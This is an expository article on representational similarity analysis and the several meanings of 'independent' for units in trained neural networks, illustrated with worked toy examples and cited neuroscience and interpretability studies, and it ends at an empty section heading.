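# Representational similarity analysis as a test of whether learned units encode independent factors

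## Units, factors and what it means for them to be independent

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) describes a brain area, or a layer of an artificial neural network, by how differently it responds to each pair of stimuli in a set. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini set out the method in 2008. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) point out in *Clustering units in neural networks* that RSA is closely related to statistical tests of whether two populations of neurons are independent. This suggests that RSA could also be used within a single trained network. If two groups of artificial neurons pass a test of independence, each may encode a different property of the data, such as an object's colour or its position. How far that inference holds depends first on what "independent" means, because researchers use the word for at least six different claims.

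### Layers, units and factors

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, writes that function as a chain:

f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾

Each link in the chain is a layer, which takes a list of numbers from the layer before and passes a new list to the layer after. Each number in the new list is the activation of one unit, or artificial neuron. For example, the networks that Lange and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits take in 784 pixel values, pass them through two layers of 64 units, and output ten numbers, one per digit. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between layers until the outputs are good enough. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle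 layers should respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

A researcher runs a set of stimuli through the network and records the activations of one layer in a response matrix, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. For a thousand digits and a layer of 64 units, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 64 columns. A trained network normally produces the same activations each time it receives the same stimulus, so all the variation within a column comes from differences between the stimuli. Whether two units are correlated therefore depends on which stimuli are in the set and how often each kind occurs.

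A factor is a property of the stimuli that can vary. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026) use the example of dSprites, a collection of simple images that differ in the shape shown and in its position and orientation. Other authors call factors sources, attributes, concepts or latent variables. A code is the rule that determines the activations of the units from the values of the factors.

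### Correlation and independence

Take two columns of a response matrix, a and b. Their covariance is the average, over all the stimuli, of the product of their deviations from their own means:

cov(a, b) = mean of (a − mean a) × (b − mean b)

The covariance is positive when the two units tend to be high together and low together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing it by the product of the standard deviations of a and b gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and +1. A correlation of zero means that the two units have no straight-line relation, though they may still be related in some other way.

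Two units are statistically independent if the probability of every pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities, p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Learning the activation of one then gives no information about the other. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) show in *Independent Component Analysis* that if a and b are independent, the mean of g(a)h(b) equals the mean of g(a) times the mean of h(b) for any functions g and h. Zero covariance is a weaker condition because it requires this equality only for g(a) = a and h(b) = b, and not for other functions such as squares or thresholds.

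Mutual information captures every kind of dependence between two variables. It is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the variables are independent and positive otherwise, as Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. For discrete variables a and b, it equals the entropy of a plus the entropy of b minus the entropy of the pair, where entropy measures uncertainty in bits.

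### Four stimuli, two codes

A small example shows how these notions differ. Suppose the stimuli are coloured dots. The factor s1 is colour, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the factor s2 is position, +1 for left and −1 for right. All four combinations occur equally often. A layer of two units can encode these factors in many ways, including a separate code and a rotated code. In the separate code, the units are u1 = s1 and u2 = s2. In the rotated code, they are r1 = (s1 + s2)/√2 and r2 = (s1 − s2)/√2.

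| Stimulus | s1 | s2 | u1 (separate) | u2 (separate) | r1 (rotated) | r2 (rotated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, left | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +√2 | 0 |
| red, right | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +√2 |
| blue, left | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 |
| blue, right | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

The last four columns are two response matrices. If each stimulus is plotted as a point with the two activations as coordinates, the separate code gives a square with level sides, and the rotated code gives the same square standing on a corner. The formula also flips one axis, but this makes no difference here. Either pair of activations is enough to work out the colour and position exactly, so both codes preserve everything about the stimuli.

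The units in the separate code are independent. Half of the red dots and half of the blue dots are on the left, so knowing u1 does not help predict u2.

The units of the rotated code are uncorrelated but not independent. Each has a mean of zero, and r1 × r2 is zero in every row because one of the two activations is zero, so their covariance is zero. Each unit is zero for half of the stimuli, so if the units were independent, both would be zero for a quarter of the stimuli, but they are never zero together. Independence would also give r1² × r2² a mean of 1, because r1² and r2² each have a mean of 1, but its mean is 0. Each rotated unit has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the pair has an entropy of 2 bits, so their mutual information is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. Hyvärinen and Oja use the same four points, shrunk by a factor of √2, as an example of variables that are uncorrelated but dependent.

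The units are uncorrelated at every angle of rotation, not only at 45 degrees. Rotating the separate code by an angle θ gives units whose covariance is, up to sign, sin θ cos θ times the difference between the variances of s1 and s2. Both variances are 1, so the covariance is zero. Correlation therefore cannot distinguish the code with one unit for colour and one for position from infinitely many codes that mix the two.

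Independence does better here, though only because the factors are not normally distributed. If s1 and s2 were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, Hyvärinen and Oja show that a rotation would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The rotated units would then be fully independent even though each responded to both factors, so no test of independence could detect the mixing.

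### Six claims that share a word

Loose use of "independent" has already caused trouble in neuroscience. Soto, Vucovich and Ashby (2018), in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations*, looked at research on whether the brain processes the identity of a face independently of its emotional expression. Most studies of patients with brain lesions favoured independence, but some brain-imaging studies found overlapping activity, which suggested the opposite. These apparent contradictions were very hard to interpret because the research teams had used different operational tests and no theory linked the tests.

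Six claims about trained networks need to be kept apart. One, that *the factors are independent in the data*, concerns only the stimuli. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, define this formally to mean that the joint probability of all the factor values equals the product of their separate probabilities. An early review, *Representation Learning* (2012), assumed that the explanatory factors behind real inputs tend to change independently. Träuble and colleagues reply that they rarely do in practice. For example, it is easy to imagine foot length and body height varying separately, but they are correlated in any actual group of people. Researchers usually test disentanglement methods on image collections such as dSprites, whose factors are perfectly independent, so success on them is little evidence of how well a method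 works on ordinary data.

Two groups of units in the response matrix are *uncorrelated* if every unit in one group has zero covariance with every unit in the other. They are *statistically independent* if the joint distribution of all their activations is the product of the two groups' distributions. The rotated units are uncorrelated but not independent. Lange and colleagues mention that units can be independent pair by pair while the groups they form are not. For example, suppose the separate code has a third unit, u3 = s1 × s2, which is +1 for red-left and blue-right and −1 for the other two. Every pair among u1, u2 and u3 is independent, but u1 and u2 together completely determine u3, so the groups {u1, u2} and {u3} are dependent.

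Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, call a code modular if each unit depends on at most one factor. The separate code is modular. The rotated code is mixed, meaning that single units depend on several factors. Neuroscientists call such units mixed selective, and *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* distinguishes two kinds. A linear mixed unit, such as r1, adds up its responses to the separate factors. A nonlinear one, such as u3, responds to their combination in a way that no such sum can reproduce. Researchers disagree about how common pure units are in real brains. A report on the mouse cortex in *The Transmitter* describes one camp that points to cells tuned to a single direction of motion, and another that regards such cells as exceptions that recording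 with one electrode at a time tends to favour.

*The code is orthogonal* if each factor moves activity within its own subspace, at right angles to the subspaces of the other factors, regardless of how single units respond. In the rotated code, changing a dot from blue to red changes the two activations by (+√2, +√2), wherever the dot is. Moving it from right to left changes them by (+√2, −√2), whatever its colour. The dot product of these changes is 2 − 2 = 0, so the rotated code is orthogonal as well as mixed. Every modular code is orthogonal, since different factors move different units, but an orthogonal code need not be modular. A code with units s1 and s1 + s2 is neither modular nor orthogonal, because a change of colour moves it by (2, 2) and a change of position by (0, 2), and the angle between these is 45 degrees.

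Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn orthogonal codes without being explicitly trained to. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of symbols generated by five hidden processes. Each symbol was an arbitrary number that stood for the combined output of all five, with nothing to mark its parts. Tracking the joint state of the processes would take 242 dimensions of activity, while tracking each process in its own subspace would take 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, and the subspaces for the different processes were nearly orthogonal. Wakhloo and colleagues apply the words "factorized" and "disentangled" to codes that use "independent or orthogonal directions", which shows how easily the statistical claim of independence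 can be conflated with the geometrical claim of orthogonality.

The remaining claim is that *changing one group of units changes only one aspect of the network's behaviour*. This depends on what the later layers do with the activations, which a response matrix does not record.

### Correlated factors

The difference between claims about units and claims about codes is clearest when the factors are correlated. If the four dots stay the same but red-left and blue-right each make up 40% of the data and the other two combinations 10% each, colour and position have a correlation of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the separate code, u1 still encodes only colour and u2 only position, so the code is as modular as before, but its units now have a correlation of 0.6 because the factors do. In the rotated code, the product r1 × r2 is still zero in every row and both means are still zero, so the units remain uncorrelated.

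| Code | Are the factors independent? | Correlation of the units | Are the units independent? | Modular? | Orthogonal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate, four stimuli equally common | yes | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| rotated, four stimuli equally common | yes | 0 | no | no | yes |
| s1 and s1 + s2, four stimuli equally common | yes | 0.71 | no | no | no |
| separate, colour and position correlated | no | 0.6 | no | yes | yes |
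| rotated, colour and position correlated | no | 0 | no | no | yes |

On the correlated data, a researcher who looked for uncorrelated units would reject the modular code and accept the mixed one. Träuble and colleagues trained 180 models on images in which the size of an object and the angle of view were strongly correlated, and inspected the model that scored best on a standard measure of disentanglement. Two of its units blended size and angle. One followed the main line of the correlation and the other ran at right angles to it, which is essentially the rotated code. Any training method that rewards uncorrelated units would mix colour and position in the dot example in the same way.

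When factors are correlated, forcing the units to be independent makes them less accurate. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) worked through a case in which a linear model estimates two factors from noisy observations, with one unit per factor and a correlation of 0.8 between the factors. Ordinary regression explained 91.9% of the variance in data with this correlation and 87.6% in data without it. Requiring the two units to share no mutual information lowered these figures to 69.8% and 65.0%, because units that carry accurate information about correlated factors have to be correlated themselves. Funke and colleagues therefore propose requiring the units to be independent *given* the true value of a factor. Under this requirement, the model explained 90.9% of the variance in both conditions. The separate code meets it in the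 dot example because u1 never varies among red dots alone, so u2 cannot depend on it.

Correlated factors can also have an orthogonal code. In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues linked their five processes in a chain, so that each depended on the ones above it and their states covaried. The transformer again represented each process in its own part of the representation.

When factors are correlated, whether a code looks modular depends on which factors the researcher measures. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, using a variety that is green when unripe and red when ripe. A neuron that responds to colour would be mistaken for one that represents ripeness. Modular units can also look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, with each unit devoted to one object. If an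 experimenter knows of only two of the objects, the units for the third look mixed, because its position is partly predictable from the positions of the other two.

### From activations to behaviour

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings. Much of it aims at control, which means finding the part of the network responsible for some behaviour and adjusting only that part. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that the degree of independence between concepts limits how far one can trust such adjustments in new situations. They also tested whether concepts that appear independent can be controlled separately in practice.

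Mueller and colleagues fed two small language models sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. To find units that match these concepts, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, few of them active at once. Most of the new units appeared sensitive to a single concept by the usual measures, which are based on how well the units predict the labels. They then steered the models by setting the unit that correlated best with a concept to five times its highest normal activation, and measured the effect on every concept at the final layer. The intended effect, divided by the sum of the effects on the other concepts, averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. Because that sum covers several concepts, a low score can reflect many small side effects as well as one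 large one. Even so, the scores fall far short of the clean control they had expected from the label-based measures.

When Mueller and colleagues steered two units at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. So the units did not interact, which is one more thing people may mean by "independent". Each unit still changed several concepts, and interference between the units was not the cause.

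The dots show how this can happen even with a perfect code. Suppose the next layer reads colour from the sign of u1 and position from the sign of u2 + ½u1. Both readings are correct on all four stimuli, because half of u1 is never large enough to change the sign of the sum. If u1 is set to +5, the position reading becomes u2 + 2.5, which is positive for every stimulus, so the network always outputs "left". The units were modular and statistically independent, and their effects on the position reading are additive. The stray connection caused no errors within the normal range of activations, so nothing in the training data would have removed it, and no analysis of the response matrix could have found it.

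Shai and colleagues are more hopeful about geometry. They say researchers can use a division into orthogonal subspaces to understand which behaviours they can tune independently. Their experiments measured where the activity lay but did not test this claim by steering. Mueller and colleagues studied different networks, and single units rather than whole subspaces, so their result does not refute the idea, but it does mean that someone has to run the intervention before relying on it. Lange and colleagues give another reason for caution. In 249 trained digit-recognition networks, they grouped units by how inputs drive them and, separately, by how they affect the output, and the two groupings had little in common.

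The claim a researcher needs depends on the task. Labelling single units requires a modular code. If the code is orthogonal but not modular, the labels apply to directions in activation space, which the researcher must find first. Safe editing requires the claim about behaviour. The claims also require different evidence. A response matrix is enough to test whether two groups of units are uncorrelated or independent on the stimuli used. Testing whether a code is modular or orthogonal also requires the factor values of each stimulus, and testing the claim about behaviour requires an experiment on the running network.

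## How representational similarity analysis works

To test a computer model of vision against a brain, a researcher would like to compare the model's units with the brain's neurons, but nobody knows which unit corresponds to which neuron. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) started from this correspondence problem in *Representational similarity analysis*. The problem also arises between recording methods, because an electrode can pick up a single cell, whereas functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many cells. It arises between two people, too, and between a person and a monkey. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues point out in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (2008) that a neuron-to-neuron match cannot exist even within one species, because individuals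 have different numbers of neurons. Two artificial networks of the same design have equal numbers of units, but if their training starts from different random connection strengths, the twelfth unit of one has no particular relation to the twelfth unit of the other.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing relations among stimuli. If a red dot on the left and a blue dot on the right produce very different activity in one system, a researcher can check whether they also do so in the other. This doesn't require matching units, because each comparison between dots stays inside one system. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman named the underlying idea second-order isomorphism in 1970. A first-order isomorphism would require an inner state to resemble the thing it stands for, so something in the head would have to be red when a person sees a red dot. A second-order isomorphism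 requires only that the relations among inner states match the relations among the things they stand for, so that similar dots produce similar states.

*Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) traces RSA to this tradition. It also mentions Laakso and Cottrell, who in 2000, before the method had its present name, compared the hidden units of artificial networks by correlating the dissimilarities between their activity patterns.

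### Building the dissimilarity matrix

The analysis starts with a response matrix, in which each row is the activity pattern evoked by one stimulus. For every pair of stimuli, the researcher computes how much the two rows differ and enters the result in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a square table with the stimuli along both sides. The table is symmetric and has zeros on the diagonal, so K stimuli give K(K − 1)/2 separate values, or 6 for four dots and 4,186 for 92 images. Its size doesn't depend on the number of units, so a layer of 64 units and a sample of 674 neurons give tables of the same size if both receive the same stimuli.

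There are many ways to measure the difference between two rows. The classic choice is the correlation distance:

correlation distance = 1 − r(bᵢ, bⱼ)

Here bᵢ and bⱼ are the patterns of stimuli i and j, and r is their Pearson correlation across units. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. Another choice is the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences over all units p:

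dᵢⱼ = Σₚ (bᵢₚ − bⱼₚ)²

*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) also divides this sum by the number of units, so that regions of different sizes can be compared. With only two units, leaving out the division is simpler.

In the separate code, with one unit for colour and one for position, the red-left dot has the pattern (+1, +1) and the red-right dot has (+1, −1). They differ by 0 in the first unit and by 2 in the second, so their squared distance is 0² + 2² = 4. The red-left and blue-right dots differ by 2 in both units, which gives 4 + 4 = 8. The whole RDM is:

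| | red, left | red, right | blue, left | blue, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, left | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| red, right | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| blue, left | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| blue, right | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Changing one factor moves the pattern by 4, and changing both moves it by 8. The colour unit alone would give a distance of 4 for every pair of dots that differ in colour and 0 for all other pairs. The position unit alone would do the same for position, and adding the two tables gives the one shown. The combined table doesn't show how much each unit contributed, and rotating the code leaves every distance unchanged.

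The correlation distance is undefined for five of the six pairs in this example. Computing r requires subtracting each pattern's mean across the units, which turns both (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). Neither pattern has any variation left to correlate, although the two dots differ in both colour and position. The only pair with a defined distance is red-right and blue-left, at 2. Two units are an extreme case, but in a layer of any size the subtraction removes every difference that raises or lowers all the units equally.

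Computing r also rescales each pattern to the same variance, which is a problem with brain data. Two stimuli that hardly drive a region produce patterns of almost pure noise. Their correlation is near 0 and their distance near 1, misleadingly suggesting that the region distinguishes them. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), by the Kriegeskorte Lab and its collaborators, describes Euclidean distances and their noise-corrected variants as the current standard. The toolbox can also take the square root of each squared distance, which gives 2 and 2.83 for the dots. Unsquared distances are more closely related to statistical measures of independence, such as distance correlation.

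### Removing the bias from noise

Noise makes measured distances too large on average. Even if two stimuli produced the same true pattern, their measured patterns would differ, and squaring makes every difference positive. Suppose each activation in the dot example has independent noise with a variance of 1, and the researcher averages two repetitions. The difference between two averages then has a noise variance of ½ + ½ = 1 in each unit, so the two units together add 2 to every expected squared distance. The squared distances of 4 become 6 on average, those of 8 become 10, and two dots with identical true patterns have an expected squared distance of 2.

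The remedy is to multiply only differences that come from separate repetitions. Let δₘ be the measured difference between the patterns of two stimuli in repetition m, out of M repetitions and P units. The cross-validated distance is:

d = 1/(M(M − 1)) × Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ (δₘ · δₙ) / P

With two repetitions, this estimate is the dot product of the two difference patterns, divided by P. The noise in one repetition is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the products of the two noise terms average to zero and the expected value of the estimate is the true distance. When the true distance is zero, the estimate is negative about as often as positive. Researchers have to keep the negative values because dropping them would bring the bias back.

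Diedrichsen and colleagues show that the correction increases the estimate's variance. The part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise with noise grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), where M is the number of repetitions, so it doubles with two repetitions but rises by only 11% with ten.

The bias matters more when it differs between pairs of stimuli, as it often does, because a Pearson or rank correlation between two RDMs ignores a constant added to every distance. A stimulus with fewer repetitions has inflated distances to all the others, and stimuli that follow each other closely in a scanner share some of their noise, which makes them look more alike. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no true signal and slightly correlated noise (r = 0.15) between neighbours in the sequence. They compared the data with two models, one that grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3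 with 4, and another that grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Ordinary distances favoured the first model in about 77% of the simulations, and cross-validated distances favoured it in exactly 50%. If the four conditions were the dots in the order red-left, red-right, blue-left, blue-right, the ordinary analysis would usually have favoured a colour code in a region that encoded nothing.

Noise can also be correlated between channels. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by rescaling the response space so that the noise is equal in all directions. Its cross-validated form is the crossnobis distance. A trained network that gives the same activations each time a stimulus is repeated needs none of these corrections, because its distances are exact for the stimuli in the set.

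### Comparing two matrices

To compare two systems, the researcher lists the values above the diagonal of each RDM in the same order and measures how well the two lists agree. Suppose a second network encodes the dots with the same two units, except that its colour unit takes the values +2 and −2. Of the six pairs of dots, two differ only in position, two only in colour, and two in both. The squared distances for these three kinds of pair are 4, 4 and 8 in the first network, and 4, 16 and 20 in the second.

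One measure of agreement is the cosine similarity of the two lists d and m, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cosine similarity = (d · m) / (|d| |m|)

For the two networks, this is 480 / (√192 × √1344) = 0.94. Other common measures give quite different scores for the same pair of RDMs.

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cosine similarity | the distances, with zero as a fixed point | 0.94 |
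| Pearson correlation | the distances after subtracting their mean | 0.69 |
| Spearman correlation | the ranks of the distances | 0.87 |
| Kendall's τA | the order of every two distances, with ties counting as no agreement | 0.53 |

So an RSA score has little meaning by itself. It has to stand beside other scores from the same measure.

The right measure depends on what a model predicts. The cosine suits models that predict the ratios between distances, but only if the distances are free of noise or cross-validated, because a constant bias changes the cosine. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommended rank correlations for brain data, since fMRI may distort distances in ways that preserve only their order. They preferred the rank correlation Kendall's τA when some models predict equal distances for many pairs. In their simulation,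 the Spearman correlation ranked two simplified models with many ties above the model that had generated the data. The 2025 software adds a variant of Spearman's coefficient, ρA, which handles ties properly and is much faster to compute than τA.

All these measures treat the values in an RDM as independent, but each stimulus belongs to many pairs, so an error in measuring one pattern affects every distance that involves it. Diedrichsen and colleagues worked out how these errors covary and corrected the cosine for that covariance. For ordinary distances with equal, independent noise, the corrected score is the same as linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which machine-learning researchers use to compare networks.

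### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

"Correlation" has had two uses so far, and the question of whether units are independent involves a third. All three start from the same response matrix.

| Correlation between | Computed across | Use | In the dot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| two stimuli (two rows) | units | can fill an RDM | −1 for red-right and blue-left |
| two RDMs | pairs of stimuli | scores the match between two systems | 0.69 for the two networks |
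| two units (two columns) | stimuli | shows whether the units vary together | 0 for u1 and u2 |

Diedrichsen and colleagues call a row of the response matrix an activity pattern and a column an activity profile. Ordinary RSA compares patterns with each other but never compares the profiles of different units. For a response matrix of 1,000 digits and 64 units, an RDM holds 499,500 distinct values, one for each pair of digits. A table of correlations between pairs of units would hold 2,016.

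A correlation of zero means something different in each case. If two stimuli have uncorrelated patterns, the layer responds to them in unrelated ways, but the colour and position units may or may not be independent. If two networks have uncorrelated RDMs, pairs of stimuli that are far apart in one tend to be no farther apart than average in the other, which doesn't show how the units within either network relate to each other. Only a zero correlation between two columns concerns the relation between units, and it rules out only a linear one.

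### What the 2008 studies found

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini demonstrated the method on fMRI responses to pictures of objects. They compared RDMs from early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, a region known for its response to faces, with RDMs from computational models that varied widely in complexity. The companion study by Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared two monkeys with four people, who all saw the same 92 images of animals, faces, body parts and inanimate objects. In the monkeys, electrodes recorded 674 neurons, one cell at a time, in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system. In the people, fMRI measured 316 voxels in the same part of the brain. Comparing cells directly with voxels would not have made sense, so the study is a good test of whether RSA can work without a direct comparison.

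The study used the correlation distance for both species, and the two RDMs had a Pearson correlation of 0.49. The researchers tested this against chance by shuffling the stimulus labels 10,000 times and got a p-value below 0.0001. In both species the patterns fell into two main clusters, animate and inanimate, with faces and bodies forming smaller clusters among the animate images. The division between animate and inanimate does not explain the whole match, because the correlation was still 0.51 among the animate images alone and 0.20 among the inanimate ones. Among human faces the correlation was −0.05, which was not significant, but the test had little power with 12 images.

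A correlation of 0.49 means that the distances in one species account for about a quarter of the variance in the distances in the other. Noise and real differences between the species both lower the correlation, so it alone does not show how much each contributes.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also compared two regions within the same human brains. The RDMs of early visual cortex and IT had a correlation of 0.38, a kind of relation they named representational connectivity. They defined a category effect as the extra dissimilarity between an animate and an inanimate image, compared with two images of the same kind. It was 36 percentile points in IT but between 2 and 7 in early visual cortex, depending on how many voxels they included. The two regions therefore shared much of the finer similarity among images but differed on the animate-inanimate division that dominated IT, which the correlation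 alone would not have shown.

The same calculation can compare two groups of units in one artificial network, using an RDM from each group. The 2008 study used the score to measure how far two regions make the same distinctions, so what it implies about independence is a separate question.

Finally, the researchers compared IT with simple models based on colours, silhouettes and blurred images, and with one model each of early visual cortex and intermediate visual areas. None reproduced the category clusters. These models predate modern deep learning, so their failure does not show that trained networks would also fail.

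### Estimating uncertainty

Shuffling the labels remains a standard way to test whether two RDMs are related at all. The researcher applies the same random reordering to the rows and columns of one RDM, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to see how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the original. An ordinary significance test for a correlation would be wrong because distances that share a stimulus are not independent.

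Four dots are far too few for this test. There are 24 ways to order them, but the separate code's RDM is so symmetric that they produce only three different matrices, eight times each. The Pearson correlations of these matrices with the second network's RDM are 0.69, 0.28 and −0.97. The true labelling gives the highest correlation, but a third of all orderings give the same value, so the p-value is 1/3, the smallest possible with any second RDM. Nili and colleagues say this test needs at least seven stimuli, and they set their software to require 20.

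A low p-value is only weak support for a model, as Nili and colleagues stress, because many different models will match some part of a region's RDM. To judge a match, they estimate a noise ceiling, which is the score the true model would reach given the noise in the data. Correlating each subject's RDM with the average RDM of all subjects gives an upper estimate, because the average includes that subject's own data. Leaving that subject out of the average gives a lower estimate. A better model should be possible if the best one falls short of the ceiling, but better data would help more if it reaches a ceiling far below 1. For artificial networks, separately trained copies can take the place of subjects, and the ceiling then reflects how much the copies differ.

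Comparing two models also requires an estimate of how much their scores would change in a new experiment. Bootstrapping estimates this by resampling the stimuli with replacement and recomputing the scores. Some stimuli then appear more than once, and the analysis leaves out the distances between copies of the same stimulus. For a single trained network, the choice of stimuli is the main remaining source of uncertainty.

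Brain researchers usually want their results to hold for new subjects as well, and resampling both at once turns out to exaggerate the uncertainty. Schütt and colleagues (2023) show in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that this procedure counts measurement noise three times. Suppose that the choice of stimuli contributes 2 to the variance of a score, the choice of subjects 1 and noise 1, so that the true variance is 4. Resampling both gives 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. Resampling stimuli alone gives 2 + 1 = 3, and resampling subjects alone gives 1 + 1 = 2, because each picks up the noise once. The three results can be combined so that the surplus cancels:

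corrected variance = 2 × (stimuli alone + subjects alone) − both together

In the example, this is 2 × (3 + 2) − 6 = 4. The correction is approximate in practice, so Schütt and colleagues also keep the estimate between the larger single-factor result and the uncorrected result.

Models with adjustable parameters should be tested on data that were not used to fit them. Squared distances add up over units, so multiplying a unit's activations by w multiplies its contribution by w². Doubling the colour unit's activations therefore makes the first network's RDM identical to the second's, and the Pearson correlation rises from 0.69 to 1. With many units to rescale, a good fit can arise by chance. Schütt and colleagues therefore fit the weights on some stimuli and subjects and score the model on others. This excludes distances between fitting and test stimuli, so the smallest workable experiment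 has six stimuli, with three in each half and only three distances to compare.

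## What a layer's dissimilarity matrix does not say about its units

RSA can compare a brain with a network because an RDM does not depend on which unit is which. This is a serious limitation for studying how the units of a single layer relate to each other. The separate and rotated codes have identical RDMs, although the units are independent in only one of them, so nothing computed from that RDM can show whether a code's units are independent.

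A squared distance is a sum with one term per unit, and rotating the code changes the terms but not the total.

| Pair of dots | u1 | u2 | Total (separate) | r1 | r2 | Total (rotated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red-left, red-right | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| red-left, blue-left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| red-left, blue-right | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| red-right, blue-left | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
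| red-right, blue-right | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| blue-left, blue-right | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

### Two matrices from the same activations

The same thing happens in a layer of any size. Let X be the response matrix for K stimuli, and suppose that every column has a mean of zero. (Subtracting the column means shifts all the patterns by the same amount, so it changes no distance.) Multiplying X by its own transpose gives two different tables, depending on the order:

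similarity matrix: S = XXᵀ

covariance matrix: C = XᵀX / K

Each entry of S is the dot product of two stimuli's patterns, and each entry of C is the covariance of two units. The squared distances depend only on S, since dᵢⱼ = Sᵢᵢ − 2Sᵢⱼ + Sⱼⱼ. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) also gives a method for recovering S from the squared distances, which is to double-centre their table and multiply by −½. Double centring subtracts the row and column means and adds back the overall mean. For the dots, this turns the squared distances 0, 4 and 8 into the dot products 2, 0 and −2. An RDM of squared Euclidean distances therefore holds the same information as the similarity matrix of the centred responses.

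A rotation of the code multiplies X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Such matrices also include reflections and reorderings of the units. The two tables become:

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ = S

(XQ)ᵀ(XQ) / K = QᵀCQ

In the similarity matrix, Q meets its own transpose and cancels. In the covariance matrix it stays, so the relations between units generally change.

The two tables have the same non-zero eigenvalues, apart from the factor K. Suppose that v is an eigenvector of C, so that Cv = λv. Activity then has variance λ along the direction v in activation space. The list Xv gives the position of each stimulus along that direction, and multiplying S by it yields XXᵀXv = KλXv, so Xv is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue Kλ. A researcher who has only S can therefore work out how many directions the activity occupies, how much variance lies along each one and where the stimuli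 fall along it, but not the direction v itself, which specifies how much each unit contributes.

### The same distances with correlated units

In the dot example, C is also the same for both codes, but only because the factors have equal variance. Suppose colour takes the values +2 and −2 instead, so its variance is 4 while position's remains 1. The same 45-degree rotation of the units then changes C.

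| Stimulus | u1 | u2 | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, left | +2 | +1 | +2.12 | +0.71 |
| red, right | +2 | −1 | +0.71 | +2.12 |
| blue, left | −2 | +1 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| blue, right | −2 | −1 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

The separate units have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 0. The rotated units each have a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. Yet both codes have the same squared distances of 4, 16 and 20. Rotation also raises the mutual information between the units from 0 to the full 2 bits, because each rotated unit takes a different value for every dot and so identifies the dot completely.

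Both covariance matrices have eigenvalues 4 and 1. The eigenvector of S for the larger eigenvalue has one value for both red dots and the opposite value for both blue dots, so the RDM shows that the strongest direction of activity separates red from blue. It does not determine whether that direction is a single unit or an equal blend of two. When the factors have equal variance, the RDM cannot identify the colour direction either, because any blend of colour and position is then also an eigenvector.

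Rotating by other angles produces every correlation between −0.6 and 0.6 with the same RDM. Adding a third unit allows correlations outside that range. For the original dots, the colour unit can be replaced with two identical units, each with activations of ±0.71. Together they contribute 2 + 2 = 4 to the squared distance between a red and a blue dot, as the single unit did, but their correlation is 1. The new layer is a rotation of the original layer with a silent third unit added. Any layer whose activity leaves at least one direction unused can be rotated in this way, so its RDM is compatible with perfectly correlated units.

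### Why correlation distance is a partial exception

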